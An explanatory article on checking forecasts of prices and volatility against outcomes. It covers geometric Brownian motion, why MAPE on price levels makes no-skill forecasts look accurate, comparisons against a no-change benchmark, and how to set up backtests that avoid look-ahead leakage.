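# Checking forecasts of market prices and volatility against what happened

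## What market models predict and what can be observed afterwards

A model of a financial market is a set of equations, or a trained computer program, that turns past data into a forecast. Banks and investors use such models to value contracts, decide what to buy and work out how much they could lose. Checking a model means comparing its forecasts with what the market did later. How difficult this is depends mostly on what the model forecasts.

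### Four objects of prediction

The simplest forecast is of a price level, such as a prediction that a share trading at 100 today will trade at 104 in two weeks. A return is the percentage change in the price over a period, here a rise of 4%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. A forecast of high volatility does not indicate whether the price will rise or fall. A full distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, such as a 5% chance that the share will be below 94 in two weeks.

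Anyone who knows today's price can convert a price forecast into a return forecast and back, but the same error can look much larger in the return than in the price. Suppose a share trades at 100 and a model forecasts 104. If the price ends at 101, the forecast price was about 3% too high, but the forecast return of 4% was four times the actual return of 1%.

Researchers usually measure returns in logarithms. The log return from a price S(0) to a later price S(t) is ln(S(t)/S(0)), which for small moves nearly equals the percentage change. A rise from 100 to 105, for example, is a change of 5% and a log return of 4.88%. Log returns are convenient because they add up over successive periods, whereas percentage changes have to be compounded, as Kempthorne explains in a 2024 MIT lecture on volatility. If the price then falls back to 100, the log return is −4.88% and the two log returns sum to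 zero, while the percentage changes, +5% and −4.76%, sum to 0.24%.

### Geometric Brownian motion

The standard model of a price is geometric Brownian motion, or GBM. LibreTexts' *Geometric Brownian Motion* defines the process for a starting value of 1; with a starting price S(0) in front, the formula is

S(t) = S(0) exp((μ − σ²/2)t + σB(t))

Here S(0) is today's price and S(t) is the price t years from now. The function exp undoes the logarithm, so everything inside its brackets is a log return. The drift μ is the yearly rate at which the expected price grows, and σ is the yearly volatility. B(t) is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at zero. Its value after t years is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t, and its movements over separate periods are independent. The log price at time t is therefore normal with variance σ²t, and the expected price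 is S(0)e^(μt), as lecture notes from Ohio State University show.

The formula subtracts σ²/2 because fluctuation alone lowers the typical log return below the drift. If a share gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next, its average percentage return is zero, but an initial 100 has become 96, and the average log return is about −2% a year. With σ at 20%, σ²/2 is also 2%.

Reddy and Clinton (2016), in *Simulating Stock Prices Using Geometric Brownian Motion*, list the assumptions of geometric Brownian motion (GBM), including that prices move continuously, that only the current price matters for the future, and that log returns follow a normal distribution. Real markets violate the normality assumption fairly badly. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) reports that a standard test rejects normality for most of the instruments in its data, with extreme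 days too frequent for a normal curve. People still use GBM to forecast. In *From Present Observation to Future Uncertainty* (2026), Bouasabah fitted it to ten years of data on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

The most useful thing to learn from the formula is how its two parts grow. Expected movement accumulates in proportion to time. For a series that takes random steps with an average drift, the forecast k steps ahead is the last value plus k times the drift, as Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, writes it. The random part grows more slowly, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. Their variances add, so the variance grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation in proportion to its square root. With a drift of 8% and a volatility of 20% a year, and 252 trading days in the year, GBM gives these figures:

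| Horizon | Drift (μt) | Typical deviation (σ√t) | Deviation ÷ drift | Chance that the price ends higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trading day | 0.03% | 1.26% | 40 | 50.8% |
| Two weeks (10 trading days) | 0.32% | 3.98% | 13 | 52.4% |
| One year | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 61.8% |

Over a day the drift is practically invisible: the typical deviation is forty times as large, and the odds of a rise barely differ from a coin toss. Drift catches up with the typical deviation only after six and a quarter years. (The last column uses the average log return, which is 8% less the 2% drag, or 6% a year.)

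The phrase "the model's price forecast" can be ambiguous. With the same numbers as before, for a share now at 100, GBM gives a mean price of 108.3 a year from now, a median of 106.2 and a most likely price of 102.0, and it puts 95% of the probability between roughly 72 and 157. One practical problem with single-number forecasts, according to Tsyplakov (2013) in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, is that often nobody has specified which feature of the distribution the number should match.

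### Why returns are hard to predict and volatility is easier

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. GBM treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift. Real prices come close to this because traders act on what they can foresee. If they could foresee that a share would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today and push up its price, leaving only unforeseen news to move the price tomorrow. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey for the Reserve Bank of Australia, concludes that the random walk hypothesis for share prices is at least approximately true, although prices may trend upward to reward investors for bearing risk.

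Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* uses 4,006 daily values of the dollar-euro exchange rate, from January 1999 to December 2014. It tests the daily changes for autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. In a sample of that size, an autocorrelation must exceed about 0.03 in either direction to be statistically significant, and overall those of the daily changes do not. The average daily change was 0.000012, with a standard error ten times as large, so it could not be distinguished from zero with sixteen years of data.

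More frequent data would not have improved the estimate of the drift. Under GBM, as Kempthorne points out, the estimate of the average log return is the total log return divided by the length of the period, so it depends only on the first and last prices. With a volatility of 20% a year, even 25 years of prices give that estimate a standard error of 4 percentage points a year. The volatility estimate, by contrast, becomes more precise with each additional observation within the period.

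Volatility is also easier to forecast because it clusters, meaning that turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and calm days tend to follow calm ones. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that the daily returns of a representative stock show essentially no dependence on earlier returns beyond the first few days. The squared returns, which measure the size of a move but not its direction, remain correlated with their own past for as long as 50 trading days. Speculation removes predictable returns but not this pattern, because a trader who knows only that tomorrow will be turbulent does not know whether to buy or sell the share.

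Practitioners have used the clustering for decades. RiskMetrics, a system that the bank J.P. Morgan created in the 1990s, estimates volatility from a weighted average of past squared returns in which each day counts for a fixed fraction of the day after it. Kempthorne notes that the fractions that predicted best were mostly around 0.95. At 0.95, about half the weight falls on the latest fourteen trading days, so volatility changes slowly enough for the past few weeks to be a decent guide to tomorrow's volatility. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) accepts that volatility is partly predictable but calls improving on existing forecasts of it highly non-trivial.

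### Benchmarks, backtests and live tests

If prices are close to a random walk, the obvious forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. This no-change forecast, also known as the naive or persistence forecast, requires no statistics, and Duke University recommends it as a benchmark for more complicated models. A price model that cannot beat it adds nothing to the latest quoted price. The counterpart for volatility, which Kempthorne also uses as a starting point, is the forecast that the next period's volatility will equal the latest estimate.

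A fair comparison also depends on which data the model has already used. In-sample data are those used to build, fit or choose the model, and out-of-sample data are the rest. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit random variation in its in-sample data as well as real patterns, so its errors there tend to understate its later errors. In a worked example, Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* fits a random walk with drift to the first 80 of 100 observations and holds back the last 20. The average squared error is 0.89 on the first 80 and 1.02 on the last 20. This small gap is reassuring, because a large one would suggest that the model had been fitted to noise.

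Forecasts of share returns have done less well on this test. From the 1980s, economists reported that certain economic variables correlated with later returns. According to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), Welch and Goyal challenged those findings in 2008 by testing whether the same variables could predict, out of sample, how far shares would outperform safe assets. Their paper prompted a search for better methods that continues today.

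In a backtest, the tester steps through past dates, works out what the model would have forecast at each one, and compares this with what followed. Reddy and Clinton, for example, estimated the volatility of fifty large Australian shares from 2013 prices and, after 2014 was over, compared simulated prices for that year with the real ones. In a live test, the forecaster records the forecast before the outcome exists. A live test takes as long as the period it covers, whereas a tester can quickly run many backtests and keep the model that happened to do best on the data held back. Those data are then no longer out-of-sample, because they helped to choose the model.

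### What anyone can observe afterwards

Exchanges publish prices, so a price forecast can be checked against a definite value once the forecast date arrives, and returns are simple to calculate from those prices. The checker only has to choose which price to use, such as the closing price, and use it consistently.

Volatility is a property of the process that generates returns and cannot be observed directly, so anyone checking a forecast has to estimate the "actual" volatility from the returns or another observable proxy. Kempthorne compares several estimates for the S&P 500, some built from closing prices alone and others that also use each day's highs and lows. The estimates peak at the same times but can differ significantly in size. The same forecast may therefore look better or worse depending on which estimate it is compared with.

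A distribution is even harder to observe, because each date yields only one draw from it. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that a share will end below 94, and the share ends at 93. The model may be wrong, or it may be right and this was one of the one in twenty cases in which the share ends below 94. One outcome is not enough to tell, although an outcome to which the model gave almost no chance would be strong evidence against it. Tsyplakov therefore judges such forecasts by their average score over a series of forecasts and outcomes.

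### Cowles's test of the forecasters

Alfred Cowles ran an investment service in Colorado Springs. After the crash of 1929, which most forecasters had failed to foresee, he stopped issuing forecasts and began to check other people's. His paper "Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?" appeared in 1933 in the new journal *Econometrica*. According to Kapuria-Foreman, in *The Cowles Commission*, it examined how well 16 financial services and the 20 largest fire insurance companies in the United States chose individual shares, and how well 24 financial publications predicted the direction of the whole market from January 1928 to June 1932. The test of the publications was a live test in the sense used above, because they printed their advice before the market moved and Cowles scored it afterwards.

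Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* reports that the 16 services made about 7,500 recommendations, which on average did 1.43% a year worse than the average common stock. It also reports that the insurers' choices did 1.20% a year worse, and that the 24 publications did 4% a year worse than the average of purely random performances.

Cowles also tested whether the best individual records showed skill or just luck. He simulated random portfolios with playing cards (ETF Trends, 2013) and found that the 16 services did no better than 16 random series of recommendations (*The Cowles Commission Comes to Chicago*). Among the 24 publications, the most successful did little, if at all, better than chance, and there was some evidence that the least successful did worse than chance could explain.

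Cowles's 1944 follow-up, reprinted in *Bibliographie financière*, explains how he turned written forecasts into numbers. Two readers independently judged how optimistic each forecast was and gave it a grade. Cowles then converted the average grade into the share of an investor's money that would have been in the market. He compared the results with those of an investor who always kept half the money in shares. Over periods of up to fifteen and a half years, 11 forecasters beat that benchmark by an average of only 0.2% a year.

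Cowles also tested 26 years of forecasts by William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, but his verdict on them has not held up well. Schuster's *Fifty-Fifty* (2003) reports that 45 of Hamilton's 90 forecasts were right and that following them would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% for the benchmark index. But Cowles compared raw returns, and an investor who sometimes leaves the market takes less risk than one who never does. When Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar adjusted for risk in *The Dow Theory* (1998), Hamilton's record came out positive.

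Cowles came to think that share prices had some structure. The 1944 paper repeats a count he had made with Herbert Jones, in which monthly prices from 1836 to 1935 continued in the same direction 748 times and reversed 450 times, whereas a random walk would be expected to split about evenly. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010) notes that Cowles and the economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that this was partly an artefact of averaging. When prices are averaged over each month, part of a move that begins late in one month shows up in the next month's average, so the series seems to have momentum even when the underlying prices have none.

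## Why predicted prices close to actual prices prove little

Many published studies fit GBM to a few weeks or months of share prices, forecast the weeks that follow and report how close the forecasts came. They usually measure this with the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the size of each day's miss as a percentage of the actual price, averaged over all the days.

Most of these studies use the same scale to rate forecasts. A MAPE below 10% counts as "highly accurate" or "very good", 11% to 20% as good, 21% to 50% as reasonable, and anything higher as inaccurate. These thresholds are the same however volatile the share is and however far ahead the forecast is made. Short-term GBM forecasts usually get the top rating, but so would forecasts that simply repeated the last known price.

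### The two-week claim

In *Forecasting Share Prices of Small Size Companies in Bursa Malaysia*, Zainol Abidin and Mohd Jaffar (2014) applied GBM to small companies on the Malaysian stock exchange. They concluded from the low MAPE that the model can forecast closing prices up to two weeks ahead, and that one week of data is enough to fit it. Reddy and Clinton took their grading scale from this paper, and later studies have repeated the two-week claim. In *An Application of Geometric Brownian Motion (GBM) in Forecasting Stock Price*, Khairuddin, Ahamad Sofian and colleagues (2023) fitted the model to two weeks of prices for ten small Malaysian companies and forecast the next two weeks. They found MAPEs from 1% to 8% and took this as support for the 2014 paper.

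One week of prices is very little data for a forecast. If a share has a daily volatility of 1.5%, the average of five daily returns has a standard error of 0.67% a day, or about 170% a year. Over ten trading days, this adds up to a standard error of 6.7% in the forecast. The price typically moves by only 4.7% in that time, so using the fitted drift can easily make the forecast less accurate than assuming the price won't change.

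*Share price dynamics of listed companies on the Dhaka stock exchange* (Miah, 2025) used a longer history. It estimated the drift and volatility of each share price for 20 randomly selected companies, using daily prices from the first four months of 2024. It then simulated several price paths per company for the next 30 to 35 trading days and used their average as the forecast. The MAPEs ranged from 0.15% to 7.78%, so all 20 forecasts were rated "very good".

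Miah also tested whether the average simulated price differed from the average actual price. In such a test, a p-value below 0.05 is evidence that the two averages differ, so a good forecast should produce a high p-value. The p-values are below 0.05 for 15 of the 20 companies, so the test rejected three quarters of the forecasts. Miah, however, counted significant differences as successes. He marked 16 companies as "significant", one of them by mistake, since its p-value is 0.311, and reported a success rate of 80%.

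The test would be unsound even if he had read it correctly. A standard test of means assumes independent observations, but each day's price is the previous day's price plus a small change, so thirty daily prices contain far less information than thirty independent ones. For a random walk of 30 days, the usual formula makes the standard error of the average nearly eight times too small. The test would then reject about four in five forecasts even if every one equalled the true expected price, so the 15 rejections are not much evidence against GBM either.

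### What the no-change forecast scores

Suppose that the log price follows a random walk with no drift and a daily volatility of σ. The no-change forecast for h days ahead then misses by the whole h-day return, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√h. If that return is normal, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

expected error after h days ≈ 0.8 × σ × √h

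With a daily volatility of 1.5%, the expected error is 1.2% after one day and 3.8% after ten. A two-week MAPE averages the errors of days 1 to 10. The average of the square roots of 1 to 10 is 2.25, so the expected MAPE is 0.8 × 1.5% × 2.25, or about 2.7%. For the expected MAPE to reach 10%, the share would need a daily volatility of about 5.6%, or roughly 89% a year. The most volatile of Reddy and Clinton's fifty Australian shares had an annual volatility of 48%.

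The expected error grows smoothly with the square root of time, with no break at two weeks. At a daily volatility of 1.5%, the no-change forecast stays in the "highly accurate" grade for about seven months. Reddy and Clinton's results follow much the same curve. The shares they studied had an average volatility of 24% a year, or 1.5% a day, and the third column below applies the formula to that figure.

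| Horizon | MAPE of GBM simulations (Reddy and Clinton) | Expected MAPE of no-change | Daily direction right (Reddy and Clinton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.46% | 2.0% | 52.4% |
| Two weeks | 3.35% | 2.7% | 49.8% |
| One month | 4.36% | 3.8% | 50.6% |
| Six months | 9.39% | 9.1% | 52.4% |
| Twelve months | 12.03% | 12.9% | 52.1% |

The two-week simulations were "highly accurate" on the scale, but they got the direction of daily moves right slightly less than half the time. Reddy and Clinton noticed that a coin would have done almost as well, but they gave more weight to the MAPE because, in their view, daily changes do not adequately test GBM. They have a point. Under GBM, the direction of a daily move is close to a coin toss, so a score near 50% does not count against GBM as a description of prices, but it does mean that the simulated prices were of no use as forecasts.

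Miah's errors are smaller than the formula predicts. The companies he studied had an average daily volatility of 2.4%, for which the no-change forecast should have a MAPE of about 7% over 30 days, but Miah's average was 4.3%. Under GBM the random part of the price is unpredictable, so no forecast made at the start can be expected to have errors much smaller than the volatility implies. Miah's small errors therefore suggest smaller price moves than the fitted model predicted, or a mistake in the calculation, rather than skill.

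The clearest case is Bangladesh Finance, with a daily volatility of 5.2% and a MAPE of 0.39%. At that volatility, the expected error is about 4% after one day and averages about 15% over 30 days. A unit error may explain the low MAPE. Miah's worked example for this company treats the daily figures as annual ones, so it gives the log price one month ahead a standard deviation of 1.5%, when a daily volatility of 5.2% implies about 24%. If the simulations made the same mistake, the simulated paths would have been almost flat and the forecasts close to no-change forecasts.

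*Forecasting Stock Price in Healthcare Sector by using Geometric Brownian Motion Model* (Shahruzain, Zulfemi and colleagues, 2025) applies GBM to ten Malaysian healthcare shares and reports two-week MAPEs of 1.62% to 9.95%. For one share, the glove maker Top Glove, it prints every daily forecast next to the actual price. The share fell by 26% between 31 May and 14 June 2022, and the forecasts fell with it, which a model fitted to earlier prices could hardly have foreseen. But each of the first six forecasts is within 0.03 ringgit of the previous day's actual price, so these appear to be one-day forecasts that restart from the latest price, rather than forecasts made two weeks ahead.

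The fair comparison is therefore with a no-change forecast, which uses the previous day's price as the prediction. Over the first nine forecasts, to 14 June, GBM has a MAPE of 4.8% and the no-change forecast 4.5%. Over all 21 forecasts, to the end of June, GBM has a MAPE of 4.9% and the no-change forecast 4.1%.

Shahruzain and colleagues also ranked the ten shares by forecast and actual price changes over the two weeks, and found a correlation of 88% between the rankings. If the forecasts for the other shares also restarted daily, the high correlation is unsurprising, because a forecast for 14 June that starts from the price on 13 June already includes most of the two-week change. The top-ranked share, Kossan, had a forecast rise of 95% and an actual rise of 92%. I would not expect any GBM fit to predict a near doubling in ten trading days, and a wrong starting price in the table seems a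 more likely explanation.

### Why the volatility formula drops out

To get a single forecast out of GBM, some studies average many simulated paths and others use just one path.

The average of many paths approaches the expected price, S(0)e^(μt), which is the last known price compounded at the estimated drift. Volatility does not affect the expected price, because the −σ²/2 in the GBM formula exactly offsets the amount by which volatility raises the mean. For a share at 100 with a drift of 8% a year, the average path reaches 100.3 after two weeks whether the volatility is 20% or 60%. The average path therefore approximates the expected path, not the company's true price path, as Miah writes it does. The actual price is a single random draw around the expected path.

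The volatility fed into a single simulated path affects its error only by adding noise. The simulated price moves are independent of the real ones, so their variances add. If the market's daily volatility is σ and the modeller uses s, the error after h days has a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²) × √h. The expected error is smallest when s is zero and 41% larger when s equals σ. Comparing volatility formulas by their price errors therefore tends to favour the formula that gives the lowest volatility, even if that figure is wrong.

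Shah and Ariffin (2025), in *Performance of geometric Brownian motion (GBM) with various volatility measurement models*, ran such a contest on two share indices. They compared four volatility formulas, two that use only closing prices and two that also use each day's high and low. They also tried simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a weighted average of the latest price and the previous forecast and has no random term. These are their results for the main Malaysian index:

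| Method | Volatility fed in | Mean squared error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | none | 43.10 | 0.34% |
| GBM, high-low-close | 0.0249 | 45.53 | 0.35% |
| GBM, log | 0.0303 | 46.19 | 0.35% |
| GBM, high-low | 0.0386 | 47.37 | 0.36% |
| GBM, simple | 1.1060 | 1964.03 | 2.92% |

In the table, the error rises with each increase in the volatility figure, and the order is the same for their other index, which covers shares worldwide. Among the three small figures, the squared error also rises roughly linearly with the square of the volatility, as the formula predicts. Extending that line to zero volatility gives about 44, close to the score of exponential smoothing. Shah and Ariffin concluded that the high-low-close formula suits GBM best, but the errors would follow this pattern even if that formula badly understated volatility.

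The "simple" figure is also suspect. The simple formula uses percentage returns and the "log" formula uses log returns, which are almost equal for daily moves, so the two should have given nearly the same volatility. Instead, one result is 36 times the other. The simple formula's MAPE of 2.92% still counts as highly accurate.

Because the rankings rest on so little evidence, different studies can easily reach opposite conclusions. In *Forecasting Stock Market Prices using Geometric Brownian Motion*, Zainol Abidin, Fauzi and colleagues (2025) compared the same four kinds of formula on Malaysian shares and found the simple one the most suitable. In *Surveying the best volatility measurements to forecast stock market*, Alhagyan, Misiran and Omar (2017) also judged four formulas by price MAPE, on the S&P 500, and found all their methods highly accurate.

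### Neural networks and the S&P 500

The same benchmark applies to more elaborate models. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 from the latest close and eight other series, including interest rates, unemployment and indicators of recent price trends. It tests five kinds of linear regression and two kinds of neural network, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. The plain recurrent network (RNN) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) both read the days in order, and the LSTM has extra components for retaining older information.

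Sitaula and Opitz trained the models on data up to September 2021 and tested them on the next 966 trading days, to July 2025. Training starts from random numbers, so the same network design gives slightly different forecasts each time it is trained. They therefore trained each of 24 network designs 30 times and compared the averages. Their main measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, here in index points.

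| Forecast | RMSE | MAPE | Correlation with actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Best RNN | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |

None of the network designs or regressions beat the no-change forecast on average. Without the first row, though, the errors below 1% and correlations above 0.997 might well impress a reader. The correlations are high because the index level had a standard deviation of roughly 700 points over the four years but moved only about 50 points on a typical day. Any forecast that stays near yesterday's level will follow the long swings and correlate almost perfectly with the actual series.

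*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) describes a similar result for bonds. When a neural network forecast the level of the index, its forecasts were essentially identical to the last known value. Its forecasts of log returns converged to values near zero, which also amounts to predicting that the index will barely move.

Earlier work on the S&P 500 had reported much lower errors, and Sitaula and Opitz trace this partly to how researchers computed them. Some smooth the price series before testing and then score their forecasts against the smoothed prices. Smoothing removes much of the daily movement that nobody can predict. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this can cut the RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving any forecast of a real price. The monthly averages that misled Cowles had a similar effect.

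Other researchers train a model many times and report only the best run, which can lower the RMSE by another 1 to 3 points. Among 180 runs of the single-layer RNNs, the best scored 52.99, slightly better than the no-change forecast, but the averages for those designs ranged from 56.16 to 58.79. Sitaula and Opitz say the two practices together can turn a properly measured RMSE of about 55 into a reported 34. They do not tabulate the runs behind this approximate figure, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Readers cannot detect the distortion if a paper also leaves out the no-change forecast.

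### Bitcoin and "99% accuracy"

Bitcoin is more volatile than most shares and has attracted hundreds of forecasting papers. Baquero (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Prediction*, discusses 23 of them in detail and finds no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat a no-change forecast, which uses today's price as the prediction, at horizons of one to six months across different market conditions. The evidence for these longer horizons is thin because it comes from one preprint that Baquero co-wrote. That preprint tested corrections to the no-change forecast in five separate periods between 2016 and 2026, and the fitting procedure set the correction to zero every time. At 1, 7 and 30 days, the survey relies on Puoti and colleagues, who tested 12 models on cryptocurrencies and found that naive forecasts did better than complex ones.

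The evidence on daily forecasts is more mixed. Gradojevic and colleagues, whom Baquero also cites, found that a machine-learning model beat the random walk at a daily frequency, though not at an hourly one. Arain and Snudden examined whether such gains in accuracy would make money. They found that only two of 12 predictive indices produced significant excess profits, and only when prices were swinging widely.

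Sellers of prediction services advertise accuracies of 95% to 99%. Baquero attributes these figures to the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) on price levels, with "accuracy" presumably meaning 100% minus the error. If an asset has a daily volatility of 3%, forecasting that tomorrow's price will equal today's gives an average error of 2.4%, or an "accuracy" of 97.6%. Most predictors in Arain and Snudden's tests got the direction of Bitcoin's price right about half the time, and the best managed about 57%.

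### Better ways to score a price forecast

One fix is to score forecasts of returns instead of prices. In logarithms, the error is the same either way, because the forecast and the outcome start from the same known price, but it is now compared with the return, which is much smaller than the price. MAPE is unsuitable for returns because many daily returns are close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous percentages. Average squared or absolute errors work better.

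When a model predicts returns instead of prices, the equivalent of a no-change price forecast is a return of zero, as Baquero sets out, and not a repeat of yesterday's return. If returns are independent with mean zero and variance σ², a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of σ², while repeating yesterday's return has one of 2σ². A model that always predicts zero would therefore have half the expected squared error of a benchmark that repeats yesterday's return, even though it uses no market data.

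Errors are also easier to judge as a ratio to the error of the no-change forecast on the same dates. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* computes its relative measures this way. A ratio below 1 means the model did better. The best network in the S&P 500 study has an RMSE ratio of 1.015, so it did slightly worse. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* describes a cruder alternative called Percent Better, the share of forecasts in which a method comes closer to the actual value than the no-change forecast does. It is easy to understand, but it gives a narrow win and a huge loss equal weight.

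Researchers who forecast returns often use the out-of-sample R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

Both sums cover the same out-of-sample dates, and the benchmark forecast is usually zero (no change) or the average return up to the forecast date. A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches the benchmark scores 0, and a model that does worse than the benchmark scores below 0. Against the no-change benchmark, the best network in the S&P 500 study scores about −3%. The same forecasts have a correlation of 0.9972 with the index level, which squares to 99.4%.

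Good scores on this measure are small. Yae and Tian, another of the studies in Baquero's survey, reached at most 2.7% for Bitcoin returns. If returns are normally distributed, a model with an R-squared of 1% gets the direction right about 53% of the time, which could be valuable to an investor who can trade cheaply. The same model would reduce a MAPE of 2.70% only to about 2.69%. So MAPE on prices makes models without skill look accurate and hides most of the skill that a good model might have.

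Finally, the loss function should match the statistic the forecaster means to report. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the distribution, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median. MAPE is lowest below the median because it divides by the actual price, which gives more weight to low outcomes. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out that a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the actual value, while one that is too high has no such limit.

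The best forecast for MAPE can be worked out exactly. Divide the probability of each outcome by the outcome itself, rescale the results so that they sum to one, and take the median of this new distribution. Under GBM, for a share now at 100 with a drift of 8% and a volatility of 20%, the three losses lead to three different forecasts for a year ahead:

| Loss | Best forecast | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
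| Squared error | Mean | S(0)exp(μt) | 108.3 |
| Absolute error | Median | S(0)exp((μ − σ²/2)t) | 106.2 |
| MAPE | Below the median | S(0)exp((μ − 3σ²/2)t) | 102.0 |

With a volatility of 60% and the same drift, the mean would still be 108.3, but the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE would be 63.1. A forecaster judged by MAPE would therefore do best to predict a 37% fall in a share whose price is expected to rise by 8%. Over two weeks at a volatility of 20%, the three forecasts differ by less than 0.3%, so the choice of loss function matters mainly for long horizons and very volatile assets.

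## Setting up a backtest that keeps future information out

A backtest is not evidence of forecasting skill if the model had access to data from after the forecast date, even with the right benchmark and score. This fault, called look-ahead, can make a worthless model look very accurate. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones does not by itself prevent it.

### The procedure

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last data point known when the forecast is made the forecast origin, and the length of time that the forecast covers the horizon. A backtest then runs as follows:

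1. Fix the forecast date and time, the horizon and the target. An example is a forecast, made after today's close, of the return from tomorrow's opening price to the opening price five trading days later.
2. List the inputs that existed at that minute, each with the time at which it became public.
3. Fit the model to earlier data only, using only examples whose outcomes were already known.
4. Make the forecast and store it.
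5. Step forward to the next forecast date and add the data that have come out since.
6. Refit the model, on a schedule chosen in advance, and repeat until the data run out.

A backtest should refit the model as often as the user would in practice. A bank that refits its model once a year learns little from a backtest that refits it every night.

### Fixed split, expanding window or rolling window

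There are three common ways to choose the training data. With data from 2016 to 2025 and tests that start in 2021, they work like this:

| Scheme | Training data for the 2021 test | For the 2022 test | For the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 2016–2020 | 2016–2020 | 2016–2020 |
| Expanding window | 2016–2020 | 2016–2021 | 2016–2024 |
| Rolling window | 2016–2020 | 2017–2021 | 2020–2024 |

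A fixed split takes less computation than refitting because each model is fit only once. With a fixed split, Sitaula and Opitz needed 720 training runs for the networks in their S&P 500 study. Monthly refitting would have taken more than 30,000. But a model fit once is years out of date by the end of the test, and its score depends heavily on whether a single training period resembled what followed.

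An expanding window keeps all past data in the training set. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer it, especially for short series. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends it for estimating how a model would perform live, but advises reporting each test period separately. The model trains on more data for later periods, so an average over all periods can understate how well it would perform now.

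A rolling window drops the oldest data, which helps if the market has changed, and keeps the amount of training data constant. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026) uses 500-day windows so that differences between test periods reflect the market and not the sample size. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends whichever window better mimics how the model will run in practice.

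Drift takes much more data to estimate than volatility, so a rolling window that suits a volatility model can be far too short for a model of drift. If returns are independent and normal with a volatility of 20% a year, the standard error from 500 trading days is about 3% of the volatility's value for the volatility estimate, but 14 percentage points for the average yearly return.

All three schemes test a model on the single sequence of events that happened. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) warns that a model can end up fitted to the particular order of those events.

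### The gap between training and test data

Suppose a model forecasts ten-day returns and makes its first test forecast after the close on day 500. The backtest has to leave out the training examples from days 491 to 499, because their returns end on days 501 to 509, inside the test period. It can keep the example from day 490, whose return ends on day 500. In general, when the target covers h periods, the backtest has to leave out the last h − 1 training examples. The forecasting program that *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes has a setting for this, but users must switch it on.

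These few examples can badly distort the backtest. If daily returns are independent and equally volatile, two h-day returns that start d days apart have a correlation of 1 − d/h. The ten-day return from day 499 therefore has a correlation of 0.9 with the first return the model has to forecast.

Shuffling the data makes leakage much worse. In many fields, researchers assign examples to the training and test sets at random. With daily market data, this would put most test days right between training days that have almost the same outcome. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* calls shuffled data unusable whenever targets overlap or observations depend on their neighbours.

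Some researchers leave a longer gap because the inputs overlap as well. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* trains on 500 days, uses the next 60 to choose between versions of the model, discards 20 and tests on the following 125. The inputs summarise up to 20 past days, so without the gap the first test days would share input data with the days before the test. The gap makes the test more independent of the training, but the overlap it removes is not look-ahead, because a real forecaster would also have had those past prices.

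A delay in confirming the outcome can let future information into a backtest, and it is easy to miss. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) forecasts the start of rare episodes up to 20 days ahead. An episode counts only if it lasts long enough, and confirming that takes about seven more days. Adding the 60 days of past data used as inputs brings the required gap to 87 trading days, and the study uses 140.

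*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* suggests, as a general rule, leaving a gap between the training and test data equal to the target's horizon plus two to three times the half-life of the correlation in the data (the time it takes to halve). For a ten-day target and a half-life of 20 days, the gap is 50 to 70 days. The drawback of a long gap is that the model's fitted parameters are already months old when each test begins.

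### How much different leaks matter

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of several leaks by breaking one rule at a time and keeping everything else the same. They used 439 large American shares and 186 Chinese ones, with yearly tests from 2016 to 2024. In the version without leaks, the model ranks the shares using data up to the close, and the backtest buys the top tenth at the next day's open.

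Their main measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, here after trading costs. The clean backtests had Sharpe ratios between −0.20 and 0.93. These are the changes for ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, with a five-day target:

| Rule broken | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sharpe ratio of the clean backtest) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
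| Averages used as inputs reach three days into the future | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Trades at the open use data from the whole day | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Trades at the close use data that include that close | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Links between shares come from past and future returns | −0.05 | −0.05 |
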